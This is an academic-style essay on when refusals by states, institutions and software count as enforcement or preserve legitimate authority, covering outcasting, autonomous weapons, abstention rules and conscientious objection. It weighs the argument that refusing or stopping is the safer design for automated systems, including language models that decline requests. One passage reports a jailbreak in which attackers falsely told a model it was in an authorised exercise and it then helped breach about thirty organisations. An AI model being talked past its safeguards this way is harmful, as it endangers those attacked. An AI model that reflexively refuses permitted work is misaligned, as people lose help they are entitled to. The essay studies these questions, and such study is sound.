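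Hathaway and Shapiro found a real example of only one of the eight possible arrangements in which uninjured states may join in punishing another state without a prior ruling. If every state could punish every other on its own judgment, cooperation might break down.

They also admit that outcasting favours the strong. A refusal has little force against someone who doesn't need what the refuser has. Antigua won a WTO case against the United States over internet gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations worth $21 million a year, far less than it had asked for. By 2011 Antigua had not done so. It bought 58.2% of its imports from the United States, so a quarrel would have hurt it badly. Outcasting was also weak against Burma, which was so isolated that other countries had few benefits left to take away.

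### When a refusal needs force behind it

If a government recalls its ambassador or stops trading with a neighbour, the neighbour can't keep the benefit by ignoring the decision, because the benefit was the government's own cooperation. A port that forbids a substandard oil tanker to sail is in a weaker position, because the crew can start the engines and leave unless the port is ready to stop them. According to Hathaway and Shapiro, a refusal can work without the threat of violence where the benefit depends only on what the refuser does, but may need that threat where the benefit is permission to act.

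Software can remove this difference. If a tanker's engine needed a code from the port to start, the port could keep the tanker in the harbour by not sending the code.

Lazar calls automated systems "automatic authorities" when some people use them to exercise power over others by largely determining "what we may know, what we may have, and what our options will be". Some work like Weggemans's computerised gate. For example, Meta put a four-foot boundary around each user's figure in its virtual world, Horizon, so that users could not grope one another there.

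Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, adds that people who deal with one another through a company's software can break the company's rules only if the software allows it. The company can also shut them out of a market or cut them off from people they know.

Lazar applies this to language models. As he describes the training, one copy of a model writes pairs of answers to many requests, another copy ranks the answers against a set of written principles, and further training makes the model favour answers like those that ranked higher. Developers call this aligning the model with human values. Lazar argues that its real target is the user, who can no longer get the model to explain how to build a bomb, and he concludes that such models govern their users.

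"Govern" is a strong word for this. The refusals do make people's use of the model match the developer's rules about what it may be used for. But Lazar notes that such a system removes an option only for people acting through it, and a user who wants the instructions can look elsewhere. Declining one request is also not outcasting, because the user keeps everything else the model offers. Closing his account because he asked would be outcasting, and how much that mattered would depend on how badly he needed the account.

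### Kleinfeld's limit

Kleinfeld (2011), in *Enforcement and the Concept of Law*, accepts that outcasting can enforce law and that enforcement needs neither violence nor the legal system's own officials. But he thinks Hathaway and Shapiro never properly explain what enforcement is, and so cannot exclude consequences that merely happen to follow when someone breaks a rule.

He builds his own definition from examples. In *The Little Prince*, a king orders the sun to set at its usual time. The sun sets, but nobody would say that the king enforced his order. Next, suppose a court orders a thief to return a painting to a museum, in a country where people ignore such orders, and the car carrying the painting crashes and throws it back into the building. The painting is back, but nobody enforced the order, because no power brought about the return. Finally, suppose an art lover persuades the thief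 to return the painting. This time a power did bring about the return, but it was her eloquence and not the law.

Kleinfeld concludes that legal enforcement is an activity in which "a legally constituted power is applied to make the law's dictates actual". A power is legally constituted when it rests on one of Hathaway and Shapiro's secondary enforcement rules. Priests followed such a rule when they refused the sacraments to excommunicated people, and a WTO member follows one when it retaliates after a ruling.

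Public anger does not pass this test. When the Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to hand over the Watergate tapes, he complied. Hathaway and Shapiro argue that the prospect of impeachment, and of the dishonour and scorn he would have faced for resisting it, helped enforce the law against him. Kleinfeld grants that people may obey the law because they fear being hated, but denies that this makes hatred a form of legal enforcement.

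He adds that Hathaway and Shapiro have described a mechanism without showing that it works. This matters more on his definition than on theirs, because he thinks enforcement aims to bring about what rules require. If other countries stop a state's mail and that state keeps blocking theirs, they have tried to enforce the postal treaty and failed.

His test may be too broad, because a secondary enforcement rule may either require or permit a refusal, and the law permits shopkeepers to turn away customers for all sorts of reasons. If this general permission were enough, a grocer who refused to serve a tax cheat would be enforcing tax law. Kleinfeld's discussion of the WTO suggests a narrower reading, in which the breach gives the injured member permission to do something the rules otherwise prohibit. The grocer could have refused anyway. But counting only otherwise prohibited acts would exclude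 too much, since a state that stops trading because the Security Council orders it to might have been free to stop without the order. It seems better to ask whether a legal rule directs or authorises the refusal as a response to the breach.

Kleinfeld defines legal enforcement, but people also enforce rules that are not laws. A tennis club that locks out a member who has not paid their fees is enforcing its own rules. One can similarly ask whether the club's rules provide for the lockout or the secretary just dislikes the member.

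### Does this make every "no" coercive?

There are two older arguments that a refusal can be an exercise of power even when it punishes nobody. The lawyer and economist Robert Hale argued in 1923 that an owner's legal right to withhold property is a means of coercion. A baker who will not sell bread to a hungry woman is declining to help her, but the law also forbids her to take the bread, and the police will remove her if she tries. She has to meet his terms or go without, partly because the state backs his refusal with force.

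The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that people also exercise power by keeping matters from coming to a decision. If the chair of a council never puts a complaint on the agenda, nobody has to vote it down. Lazar draws on the debate they contributed to, and their point applies to software. If a benefits office's online complaint form has no option for a failed fingerprint scan, the woman with the worn fingertips can't submit her complaint, so the office never has to rule on it.

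Someone could object that if a baker coerces people by keeping his bread, then a stranger also coerces them by keeping his twenty dollars. Every refusal would then be coercive, and we could no longer use the word to pick out the refusals that need a defence.

It is more useful to distinguish coercion from enforcement than to accept that coercion is everywhere and deny that it is always wrong. That reply is consistent, but we would still need another way to tell refusals apart. Enforcement requires a rule that other people are expected to follow. The stranger has no such rule, and neither does a baker who merely keeps his bread, although the police who protect his shop are enforcing the law against theft. If all the bakers in a town agree not to sell to anyone who crosses a picket line, each refusal enforces their rule, even if the customer hears the same words in both cases.

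A drawback of this reply is that some of the harshest refusals don't count as enforcement. If the only baker in a remote village refuses to serve a family he dislikes, he isn't enforcing a rule, but they may go hungry. He still has a great deal of power over them and may have to justify how he uses it. So whether a refusal enforces a rule can't be the only test of whether it needs justifying.

### When silence counts as an answer

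A refuser may not have to say no. Under the US Constitution, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill or return it to Congress. If he does neither, the bill becomes law. But if Congress's adjournment prevents him from returning it, the bill dies. This is called a pocket veto. The president does nothing in either case, and the rule determines whether the bill becomes law.

In France, applicants who got no answer from an office within two months generally had to treat the silence as a refusal. A 2013 law made silence mean acceptance for a large range of applications, though with many exceptions. An office too overworked to answer may now grant a request that its silence would once have refused.

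Silence can also bind the party that stays silent. Hathaway and Shapiro mention that the World Health Organization can adopt health regulations that bind every member state that does not expressly opt out in time.

In each case somebody wrote a rule that turns inaction into a decision, and writing such a rule is an exercise of authority. A department does the same when it programs its terminals to treat a missing reply from the fingerprint database as a failed match. It can't say that nothing happened, because its own rule made the missing reply count as a "no".

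### Four refusals compared

A terminal with a dead sensor cannot pay anyone. By Lazar's test it exercises no power, since it could not have done otherwise, and it does not enforce anything either. If an impostor is at the counter when the sensor fails, he goes home without money. The benefit rules are meant to produce that result, but it is not enforcement, just as the return of Kleinfeld's painting to its museum was not. The department may still be exercising power if it leaves the sensor broken, or authority if its rules treat a failed reading as a final rejection.

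A declined loan is different because the bank could have granted it. Lazar counts loan decisions as exercises of power because they distribute resources that affect people's lives. But a bank that turns someone down because her income is too low is not enforcing a rule against her. Its criteria are instructions to its own staff about when to lend, and they do not require her to earn more. If all the banks in a country agreed to refuse anyone who had defaulted on a debt until she paid it, they would be outcasting her. On Kleinfeld's test, this would be legal enforcement only if the law directed or authorised them to refuse defaulters.

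A firm that processes card payments for online shops may ban the sale of counterfeit goods and have its software close the account of a shop that sells fake watches. This is enforcement, because the firm has a rule about what shops may do and uses the loss of its service to make them comply. It doesn't need police, because the shop can't process the payments without the firm.

Whether the firm is enforcing the law is a separate question. If a court has ordered it to stop serving the shop, it is much like the employer who must hold back a driver's wages. If it acts only under its terms of service, it is enforcing those terms rather than the law, even if selling fake watches is also a crime. If it drops a shop that has broken no rule because customers are angry, its refusal is closer to the scorn Nixon feared.

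The payment firm also lacks the restraints that states usually accept. It may close the account before any neutral body has found a breach, and it may stop all of the shop's sales because of one product. The firm is also an outsider, since the injured parties are the shop's customers and the real watchmaker. Hathaway and Shapiro found that states very rarely act as outsiders without a prior ruling. States have reason to be careful, since reckless punishment could wreck a system they all rely on. A large payment firm risks much less by wrongly cutting off one small shop. The shop may therefore have less protection than a government accused of breaking the trade rules.

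An office that refuses someone a driving licence exercises authority over her, but whether it also enforces a rule against her depends partly on why it refused. Hathaway and Shapiro list losing the right to drive among the penalties for breaking a rule, which fits someone who has driven drunk. A learner who fails the test has broken no rule, so refusing her a licence is not outcasting.

Kleinfeld's definition of enforcement is wider. He says that if Congress passed a law creating a consumer protection agency, and officials then found the money, chose its leaders and rented offices, they would have enforced that law without punishing anyone. By the same reasoning, the office enforces the law when it refuses the learner, because it uses a legal power to bring about what the law requires, which is that only competent people drive. Both she and the drunk driver could still get into a car and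 drive away, so the office, like the port with the tanker, needs the police to back up its refusal, unless the car itself checks for a licence before it starts.

Kleinfeld's definition also resolves the case of the woman with the worn fingertips. She broke no rule, so the department did not outcast her. The department enforces the benefit law when it uses its legal power to withhold payment from an impostor. But the law requires it to pay her, so when it sends her home without money, it uses this enforcement power to stop the law from being carried out.

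## The case that refusing preserves legitimate authority

Suppose a dam's gates may open only when two of its three control computers agree, because opening them by mistake would flood a campsite downstream. A cable breaks and cuts one computer off from the other two. The isolated computer can still run the gate motors, and its sensors suggest that the reservoir is too full. But its operator has not authorised it to open the gates alone, so it stays within its authority by declining.

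Some people think that declining in a case like this preserves legitimate authority. The system is staying within the limits of its right to act, not punishing anyone for breaking a rule, so the people who gave it that right have no reason to take it away.

### Failing by continuing

David Forbes, who writes about the design of autonomous systems, defends this view for software in general. He calls refusal "a legitimacy-preserving enforcement act" and complains that designers treat it as a fault, a denial of service or excessive caution, as if a system could express its authority only by acting.

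Forbes separates authority from control, and legitimacy from credibility. The dam shows why both distinctions might be useful. The isolated computer still controls the motors, but it has lost its authority to open the gates. It may also keep its credibility when it is no longer entitled to act, because its display looks normal and the staff still believe it. In a related essay, Forbes describes systems that appear healthy and carry on after their authority "has fragmented or vanished". He therefore claims that systems which cannot refuse, wait or withdraw their authority "fail by continuing".

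Forbes thinks a system needs the ability to hold back if it is to work unsupervised for long, but he does not recommend inaction. He proposes that a system's authority should have explicit limits, should shrink as uncertainty grows and should never expand by default. On these principles, a computer that controls a dam might go on reporting the water level while leaving the gates alone.

Forbes offers a conceptual framework but does not test whether systems designed this way fail less often. His dissertation draws on examples from distributed computing and infrastructure, but he states that he completed it independently and that it has not been formally peer reviewed.

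Refusing preserves a system's authority only indirectly, because exceeding authority does not automatically end it. A football referee who tries to fine a player has no right to do so, but he is still the referee for the rest of the match. Similarly, a computer that needs another computer's agreement to open the gates acts without authority if it opens them alone tonight, but it does not automatically lose its authority to open them with that agreement tomorrow. Overreaching gives the operator a reason to withdraw that authority, and declining avoids giving one. Declining cannot restore lost authority, however, and on Raz's account a system whose judgment has become unreliable has lost its claim to deference whether it acts or not.

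Stopping can be disastrous too. If the reservoir really is too full, the dam may burst while the computer stays within its limits. Engineers can make many machines safe by having them stop when something breaks, but an aircraft cannot shut down its engines in mid-air and wait for instructions. A designer therefore has to know what will happen after the system stops before calling a refusal safe.

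Talk of withdrawing authority can even help states escape scrutiny. States increasingly create waiting zones where migrants cannot get asylum or protection against being sent back to danger. A state that keeps a family in such a zone exercises authority over them, because it decides where they may go. Yet people often describe these zones as places from which the state has withdrawn its legal authority, as Ludvig Beckman (2025) explains in *Legitimate Authority, Refugees, and Legal Black Holes*. If authority can be legitimate or illegitimate only when someone exercises it, it seems to follow from this description that nobody can call what happens there illegitimate. Beckman sets out this reasoning in order to respond to it, and the state's control over where the family may go is a good reason to resist it.

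### Stopping unless someone says yes

Computer security has a similar principle of denying access unless someone has shown permission. A guard at an office door could work from a list of people who may enter or a list of people who may not. An employee missing from the first list gets stuck at the door and complains, while a burglar missing from the second walks in and has no reason to report the mistake. Mistakes in a list of permitted people do less damage and are discovered sooner, so security engineers prefer to deny access by default.

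Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, applies this principle to weapons. If a weapon acts unless a human objects, and finishes before the human can object, in practice nobody authorised what it did. The commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". Oktenli would have the weapon pause before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation does not arrive in time. The weapon could collect more sensor data on its own, but it would need a person's approval to strike near protected civilian infrastructure.

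He would put this check outside the AI model that proposes the action, because people can talk a model into doing things it would otherwise refuse. His example is a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. The attackers falsely told a model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise, and it then did most of the work of breaking into roughly thirty organisations.

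Forbes's word "enforcement" also fits a separate check better. A driver who keeps to the speed limit obeys it, but we would not say she enforces it. Likewise, a computer that declines to open the gates on its own is obeying its operator's rule. If a separate device cut the power to the motors whenever only one computer tried to open the gates, that device would be enforcing the rule against the computer.

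Gadi Lavi (2026) makes the most general proposal of this kind in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*. He argues that a decision's right to proceed must be established before software carries it out. Ordinary checks cover whether a user has permission, whether a policy allows the action or how risky it is, and Lavi thinks a decision can pass all of them and still lack the right to take effect.

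In Lavi's example, an online platform's software proposes to disable a user's account immediately. The account has been flagged repeatedly by automated checks, resembles known cases of abuse and has a history of suspicious activity, and the model is highly confident. A system that adds up these signals would disable the account. But nobody has verified the context, and the signals might come from a hacked device or coordinated false reports. Under Lavi's proposal, the lack of verification blocks the suspension however strong the other signals are, just as excellent eyesight does not make up for having no driving licence. The software then waits, asks for information or passes the case to someone else. Lavi counts this as a valid outcome, whereas many systems would record a failure.

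Lavi also offers a proof that a system that adds up scores cannot guarantee this result. The proof is weaker than it looks, because a designer could set the pass mark so high that any single failure blocks the action. Lavi would reply that such a system has become a set of strict requirements, but that makes his conclusion nearly true by definition. He leaves open how to choose the requirements, which most disputes about legitimacy would concern.

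A further problem is that designers choose which decision a system must show it has the right to make, just as a bank chooses what its payment system does when nobody intervenes. When the platform proposes a suspension, doing nothing leaves the user with her account. But Lavi also lists releasing a payment among the decisions that software should check this way. If the benefits terminal has to justify paying the claimant, doubt about her fingerprint blocks the payment, and the department can describe sending her home as restraint. If it had to justify rejecting her instead, the same doubt would block the rejection.

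Denying by default therefore protects whoever is better off when nothing happens. In an office building, that is usually the party that should be protected, and the employee refused at the door can call her manager. At the benefits counter, the default protects the department, while the claimant may need the money for rent and have nobody to call. If the department says that its default preserves its authority, it must also explain what entitled it to choose that default.

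### Soldiers and guide dogs

The soldier's duty to refuse certain orders gives the view better support. Soldiers must generally obey their commanders, but they must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, such as one to shoot prisoners. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a soldier who carries out such an order cannot escape responsibility by saying that a superior gave it.

Caponetto's private defied a valid command by refusing to fetch wood. A soldier who refuses to shoot prisoners defies an invalid one, because her commander had no right to give it. Her refusal does not reduce his legitimate authority, and an army whose soldiers refuse such orders has a better claim to obedience in other matters. The authority she helps preserve is the army's, not her own.

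This example supports less than it might seem to when applied to software. A soldier should obey unless an order is plainly unlawful, whereas the security principle of denial by default means refusing unless permission is plain. In a doubtful case, a weapon that followed the soldier's rule would fire, while one that denied by default would not. Soldiers' duty to refuse some orders therefore doesn't justify building the second weapon.

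A soldier who refuses an order makes her own judgment at the time, knowing that a court may punish her if she gets it wrong. Software cannot be punished, and its refusals often follow from choices that other people made months earlier. A weapon's refusal to fire may be closer to a standing instruction from its manufacturer than to an act of conscience.

Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey in some situations. If a blind woman tells her dog to go forward while a car is coming, the dog stays where it is. Its refusal serves the purpose of her command, which was to cross the road safely. She also remains in charge, because she can listen for the car, wait and give the command again, and the dog does not drag her somewhere else. This shows that one can refuse a person's command without claiming a right to run her life.

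The analogy with the dog works best when software protects the person it refuses, as when a program won't delete a user's only copy of her photographs until she confirms. It fails when the software protects someone else. The dog's handler wants what the dog is trying to achieve, but a benefits claimant does not want the terminal to save the department money. A dog also refuses for a narrow range of reasons that its handler knows in advance, whereas an operator can program software to refuse for almost any reason.

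Seamus Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, uses working animals as one model for a software agent that serves the same person for weeks or months. He thinks the agent should be able to explain its refusals to that person, who can reconstruct its decisions from its logs. The agent can email only people on a fixed list, a small case of denial by default, and it checks its answers more strictly when working alone than when its operator is there to read them. Brady tested one copy of the system with one operator over 23 days and presents the results as an illustration. The relationship between agent and operator resembles the one between a dog and its handler, so the trial gives little guidance on how a terminal should refuse thousands of strangers.

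### Preventing a violation without enabling compliance

*Programmed to Obey* (Shany, 2025) reports that supporters of autonomous weapons argue they could cause less collateral harm to civilians than human-operated ones. A weapon that refused unlawful commands would seem to strengthen their case. Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly on the grounds that they cannot refuse an illegal order, which suggests that it would find them less troubling if they could.

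In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Arthur Holland Michel (2026) objects that a weapon's refusal can prevent a commander from violating the law without enabling her to comply with it. Suppose she orders a weapon to destroy a target, and it refuses because many civilians are nearby. He argues that to comply, she must be able to follow the law deliberately when she could have broken it. If she intended to break it and the weapon stopped her, she only appears to have met her obligations.

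He adds that the problem grows as the technology improves. The more directly a weapon's refusals track the law, the less room the commander has to follow the law herself, yet widely accepted standards for the lawful use of autonomous weapons require people to be able to do so. Holland Michel says that what she does is neither compliance nor noncompliance but "some third thing", even though the result on the battlefield may be the same as if she had chosen to comply.

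On Clarke's account, a person refrains from doing something only if she can do it. If the weapon will not fire at a school whatever the commander orders, the commander does not refrain from firing it at the school, because she cannot make it do so.

William Lucy's *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency* (2024) makes a similar argument about law in general. Law sets standards, publicizes them and penalizes breaches. It works through people's deliberation about what to do, and it leaves them able to disobey. Lucy contrasts this with what the legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls technological management, which changes products, places or processes so that people cannot do the unwanted thing.

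Lucy's main example is speeding. A legislature can announce a speed limit, publish the fines and have the police enforce them, or manufacturers can build cars that will not exceed the limit. The driver of such a car does not need to know the limit or decide to obey it. Lucy accepts that this could save many lives and spare the courts a lot of work, so he expects societies to do more of it.

Lucy then imagines replacing much of private law in the same way. Contracts would carry themselves out, virtual fences would keep people off one another's land, and infallible self-driving cars would end careless driving. It seems obvious that people would exercise less agency in such a society. One reply is that they could use the time saved for something better, but Lucy doubts they would get the chance, since the companies behind these technologies have shown little respect for their users' agency so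 far. Another reply is that the machines would gain whatever agency the people lost. Lucy grants that machines may be agents in a thin sense, but he thinks they are tools, valuable only for what they do for us, so the transfer would still matter.

To show that the loss is measurable, he borrows a method for measuring freedom from the philosophers Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter. If a virtual fence stops you from taking a neighbour's orange juice and nothing stops me, I have one more opportunity for agency than you do.

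The orange juice example also illustrates an objection that Lucy raises at the end of his article. The opportunity you have lost is an opportunity to steal, so why should anyone regret losing it? He answers that we could regret it only if agency has value regardless of what people do with it, and he admits he has said little about agency's value.

He could have given a better answer. He follows Carter in counting only actions, although he recognises that people also exercise agency by refraining. A driver whose car cannot speed loses not only the chance to speed but also something more attractive, the chance to keep to the limit out of care for the children who live on the street. Holland Michel thinks the commander has lost something similar.

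This loss is real, but it is hard to believe it outweighs the lives of the civilians near the target. In discussing the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument for military robots, Schieman considers the related thought that commanders want machines that act in accord with the law, whether or not the machines follow rules in any deeper sense. Schieman has a philosophical worry about this but is somewhat sympathetic, because machines that kept to the laws of war could leave all sides better off than human soldiers do.

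Holland Michel's argument is also weaker when the weapon never refuses a commander's orders. If she checks for civilians, finds some and calls off the strike, she has complied with the law for her own reasons, even if the weapon would have stopped her. The danger is that she will stop checking because she expects the weapon to do it for her. Experiments would need to test whether commanders do this.

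The person whom a system refuses may also have chosen the refusal herself. A driver who sets her speed limiter to 30 before entering a town has used her own judgment to make sure she cannot speed there. Similarly, a commander who sets a weapon not to fire near schools has exercised her agency in advance. The objection is stronger against refusals that somebody else built in and that she cannot change.

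The objection is strongest where the law requires the commander to make a judgment. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and also require commanders to take feasible precautions to spare them. If a commander orders a strike on every vehicle in a valley and relies on the weapon to reject the unlawful targets, she has not considered the civilians as the law requires, even if the weapon rejects every unlawful target. Choosing a weapon with reliable refusals may be one of her precautions, but it cannot replace all the others.

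### Refusals that people can question or override

In some cars, the accelerator pedal resists when the driver reaches the speed limit, but she can go faster by pressing harder. The resistance alerts her to the limit when she needs to know about it and leaves the decision to her. Lucy's objection barely applies to this design, since it engages the driver's deliberation at least as well as a road sign does.

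A commander who can override her weapon's refusal can once again choose to comply with the law, but only because she can also choose to break it. Designers can reduce this conflict between preserving her choice and preventing violations by requiring a second officer to agree to the override. Two people then have to think about the strike, and a single reckless commander cannot carry it out. The conflict remains, because when a refusal makes a violation impossible, nobody is free to choose against committing it.

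Being able to question a refusal is different from being able to override it. In Lucy's imagined society, people can no longer contest property records unless designers build in a way to question them. Laurence Diver (2019) makes this kind of questioning central to his account of legitimate code in *Digisprudence*. He compares writing software to making laws and worries about "computational legalism", in which code makes people follow rules, good or bad, and hides who made them and why.

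Diver argues that all code that people use directly should meet certain standards, whatever its purpose. People should be able to contest it in court and to see where it came from, what it is for and how it works. Code applies its rules rigidly, so users should have some choice. It acts immediately, so it should sometimes pause to let them understand what is happening. And because code can be hard to change once it is in use, its designers should be able to oversee it and fix problems.

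A right to question the refusal would meet much of the objection in the case of the woman at the benefits counter. She lost the chance to have someone consider her reasons, and a prompt appeal would give it back. She did not lose a chance to comply with a rule, because she did not want to break one. The commander's appeal may come too late, because the target will have moved by the time anyone hears it. Even a quick appeal would let her argue only about whether the weapon had applied the law correctly, and would not restore her choice to follow the law.

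A more practical reason to allow overrides is that the system may be wrong. A weapon might mistake a rocket launcher for an ambulance and refuse to fire while the launcher shells a town. But overrides improve things overall only if the people using them make less serious mistakes than the weapon does, and a commander who is certain she is right may be the one who most should not have that power.

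Whether a refusal preserves authority also depends partly on whether someone can override it. If the isolated computer at the dam declines to open the gates and calls an engineer who may open them, it leaves the decision with someone entitled to make it. If nobody can open the gates until the cable works again, the refusal settles the matter for everyone who lives near the reservoir. Whoever designed the system that way has exercised authority over those people and needs a right to do so.

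## When the grounds for a refusal are good enough

Whether a refusal is correct is a separate question from whether the refuser was entitled to make it. A passer-by who reads a dam's gauges better than its engineers may be right that the gates should stay shut, but she isn't entitled to keep them shut.

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that people who study automated decisions have mostly asked whether the software is accurate or fair, and much less often why the people who control it have the right to decide at all.

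### Accuracy, fairness and acceptance

Stone and Mittelstadt give an example much like Darwall's thrifty neighbour. You might make better decisions about an impulsive friend's money than she does, but you would still have no right to manage it. They conclude that accuracy, fairness, efficiency and expertise describe how well someone uses power, but cannot explain why that person should have it.

Here they side with Darwall against Raz, but their example is less decisive for the fingerprint terminal than for the friend. The friend has a strong claim to make her own mistakes with her own money, whereas a claimant has no similar claim to certify her own identity. Somebody else has to check it, and reliability is a good reason to choose one checker over another, though it still matters who chooses.

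Public acceptance cannot give a system the entitlement either, because the public can be mistaken. Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt think automated systems are especially likely to receive undeserved trust, because people stop questioning services they use every day, computers seem objective, and companies often keep the workings secret. They grant that acceptance matters in practice, since a company that loses public support may have to change what it does.

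Good results can sometimes justify a particular use of power by someone who should not have it. The apartheid government of South Africa was illegitimate, but it was right to enforce the law against murder. Similarly, a terminal that nobody had authority to install might justifiably stop a thief from collecting another person's benefit, but that would not entitle anyone to keep using the terminal.

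Stone and Mittelstadt are concerned with new relations of power, and do not demand fresh authorisation every time an organisation buys software. If the law already lets a bank set the terms of its loans, they assume the bank can do so by computer. Their example of a new relation is COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial. It gave its maker, Northpointe, an influence over detention that had belonged to the state. The fingerprint terminal could involve a similar transfer. The law may entitle the department to check identities, but if a supplier picked the minimum score and no official examined it, a company decided how many entitled people would go unpaid.

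### Consent, public reason and democratic authorisation

If accuracy and acceptance do not entitle anyone to refuse, something else has to. Stone and Mittelstadt examine three candidates from political philosophy.

Someone who freely agrees to another's power over her has little reason to complain that it violates her freedom. But consent has to be informed and voluntary, and people often don't know that software is judging them, let alone how it works. They may also have no alternative, because there is only one provider, as with a court or a benefits office, because every provider uses such software, or because the one that doesn't is too far away. Poor people tend to have the fewest alternatives, so their consent is the least likely to be valid. Stone and Mittelstadt think consent can justify this power where little is at stake. For example, a player who dislikes a game that rejects certain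 usernames can play something else.

Rawls's idea of public reason requires those in power to justify the basic terms of political life by reasons that no reasonable citizen would reject. This is a plausible test for a constitution, but it leaves too much undecided for someone configuring a program. Reasonable people can all agree that an office should pay those who are entitled and turn away impostors, yet disagree about how many entitled people it may turn away to catch one impostor. Stone and Mittelstadt allow that public reason may be enough for systems so important that they form part of society's basic structure, or within a group that shares many beliefs, such as a profession.

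Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which aims to give everyone equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. Parliaments already authorise insurers and forbid them to discriminate, but leave individual premiums to the companies. They could authorise and limit automated decisions in the same way, without voters having to choose the minimum score for a fingerprint match. Real elections fall short of equal influence because wealth and education affect who gets heard. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect process can still provide some of it.

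*Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, says more explicitly that consent and public reason can legitimate some systems, but still finds democratic authorisation more widely applicable. Democratic authorisation is easier to apply to a benefits office, which answers to one legislature, than to a company whose language model refuses requests in a hundred countries, because the model's users share no legislature.

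### Refusing because the answer is uncertain

A system entitled to refuse still needs a good reason to do so, and doubt is a common one. Engineers have a precise rule, still named after C. K. Chow, for when a machine should decline to answer. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites Chow's 1957 paper on machines that recognise characters.

Suppose a machine reads a handwritten digit and estimates that it is most likely a 7, with probability p. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and abstaining and passing the digit to a clerk carries a penalty of d. If the machine answers "7", it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the average penalty for answering is 1 − p. The machine should therefore abstain when d is less than 1 − p, which is the same as when p is below 1 − d.

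The machine does not need an exact value for p. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), abstaining costs 0.2, so the machine should answer whenever p is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

Now suppose the terminal puts the probability that the print belongs to the claimant at 0.8, so the expected loss from paying her is 0.2. When d is 0.1, the terminal should answer only above 0.9, so it should abstain. When d is 0.3, it should answer above 0.7, so it should pay her on the same evidence.

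The answer therefore depends on whose losses d includes. Suppose paying an impostor counts as a loss of 1. If abstaining means holding a woman's payment until someone checks her papers, the department might count only its clerk's time and set d at 0.1. If it also counts the likely harm to her from a delay when her rent is due, d might be 0.3. The department can apply Chow's rule with either number, but the rule doesn't determine which losses it ought to count. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version in which the loss from abstaining varies from case to case, so an office could use a higher figure for people whom a delay would harm more.

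If nobody else will look at the claimant's case, however, sending her home with nothing amounts to deciding that she is not who she says she is, rather than abstaining in Chow's sense. By the terminal's own estimate, that decision is probably false. When both kinds of error are equally bad, Chow's rule never selects the less likely answer. Refusing her is wrong with probability 0.8 and paying her is wrong with probability 0.2, so the department could defend refusing only on the grounds that paying an impostor is more than four times as bad as turning away someone entitled. If the department believes this, it should have to say so.

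The rule also depends on good probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which is impossible in practice. If engineers tuned a matcher mainly on office workers' fingerprints, a score of 0.8 may mean something different for a woman who has worked with her hands for decades. The errors would then fall mostly on people like her, even if the matcher's scores were right on average.

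### Handing the decision back

*When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) turns abstention into a policy for organisations. Under this policy, called "algorithmic resignation", an organisation deliberately withdraws or limits a system's help so that people decide without it. For example, a hospital could hide a program's diagnosis when the program is very uncertain, or when a scan looks unlike anything in its training data. The hospital would set the uncertainty threshold.

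A system may decline because of who is using it or for what purpose, as well as because it is uncertain. A hospital might give junior doctors more help than senior ones, and a law firm might let its staff use a chatbot for internal research but not for dealing with clients. A system can also decline partially, for example by showing a warning before its answer. One reason for designing systems this way is that people who rely too heavily on a system can do worse with it than either they or the system would alone.

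This policy is sensible when a competent person is ready to take over. A doctor who cannot see the program's diagnosis can still examine the patient. At the benefits office, resignation would help the claimant if the clerk could then use what he knows about her, but not if he had no power to pay.

Bhatt and Sargeant describe the benefits of resignation mainly from the organisation's side. It can save money, protect a reputation and reduce legal risk. These interests often match those of the people affected, but not always. In one of their examples, a language model declines questions bordering on legal advice and offers general legal information instead. This may protect the company that runs the model. But a tenant who has to answer an eviction notice by Monday and cannot afford a lawyer may have nobody to take over from the model, in which case its resignation is, for her, a refusal.

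### Doctors who refuse

A refuser may also be sure what someone wants but think it wrong to provide. Medical ethicists have argued for years about doctors and pharmacists who refuse to provide lawful treatments for this reason.

The philosopher Dan Brock proposed a "conventional compromise". As Harvard Medical School summarises it, a professional may refuse on grounds of conscience if she tells the patient about the treatment, refers them to a willing colleague, and the referral does not place an unreasonable burden on them. A pharmacist who objects to emergency contraception would have to tell a customer about it and send her to someone who sells it. The customer would also have to be able to get there in time, since the drug works only within 72 hours.

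Brock (2008), in *Conscientious refusal by physicians and pharmacists*, wants to protect people's moral integrity but does not think it always takes priority. Doctors and pharmacists hold state-regulated roles and have duties to the people they serve. A white doctor who sincerely believes that the races should not mix, for example, may not refuse black patients. Brock also rejects the objection that referring a patient makes the doctor complicit. He accepts that a referral involves her to some degree, but thinks her professional duty outweighs her claim to avoid all involvement. She may still tell the patient that she considers the treatment immoral.

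The physician Farr Curlin disagrees. He thinks a doctor who refers a patient for an abortion may be complicit in a grave wrong. In a survey of American doctors by Curlin and his colleagues, 71% said an objecting doctor must refer the patient, and 18% said the doctor need not.

Julian Savulescu attacks the compromise from the other side, arguing in *Conscientious objection in medicine* (2006) that a doctor's conscience has little place in modern medical care and that doctors cannot make moral judgments on their patients' behalf. *In the Literature* (2013), an article in the AMA Journal of Ethics, quotes his conclusion that people who won't provide lawful, efficient and beneficial care because of their values "should not be doctors". *Doctors Have no Right to Refuse Medical Assistance in Dying*, which he wrote with Udo Schuklenk, adds that referral makes no sense even to the objector, because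 someone who believes that abortion is murder can hardly see sending the patient to a colleague who will perform it as a compromise.

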